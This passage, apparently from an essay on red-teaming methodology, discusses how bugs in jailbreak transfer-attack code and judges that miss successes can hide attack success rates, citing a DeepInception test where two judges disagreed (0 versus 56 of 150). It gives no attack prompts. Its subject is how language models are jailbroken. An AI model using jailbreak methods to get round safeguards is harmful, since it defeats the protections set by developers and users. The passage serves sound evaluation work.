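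Suppose that nine bugs in ten affect the search and the tenth affects how inputs reach the target. The first check reproduces a published attack on its source model, and the second inspects the loss curve on that model. Both detect every search bug, but neither uses the code that sends inputs to the target. After the first pass, any remaining bug is a delivery bug, and the second check will pass it every time. The chance of a bug therefore stays at about 11%. (It rises slightly, to 12%, if working code still fails the second check one time in ten.)

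Adding trials doesn't help either if the judge can't recognise a certain kind of success. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the DeepInception attack in 150 cases, one judge found 0 successes and another found 56. The zero alone would give an upper limit of 2% on the success rate. That limit allows for chance variation in the model's answers, but not for successes the judge can't recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

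In the delivery example, a better second check would be to attack the target directly, sending the inputs through the same code as the transfer test. If 10% of code with a delivery bug and 90% of working code passed that check, a pass would reduce the chance of a bug to 1.3%.
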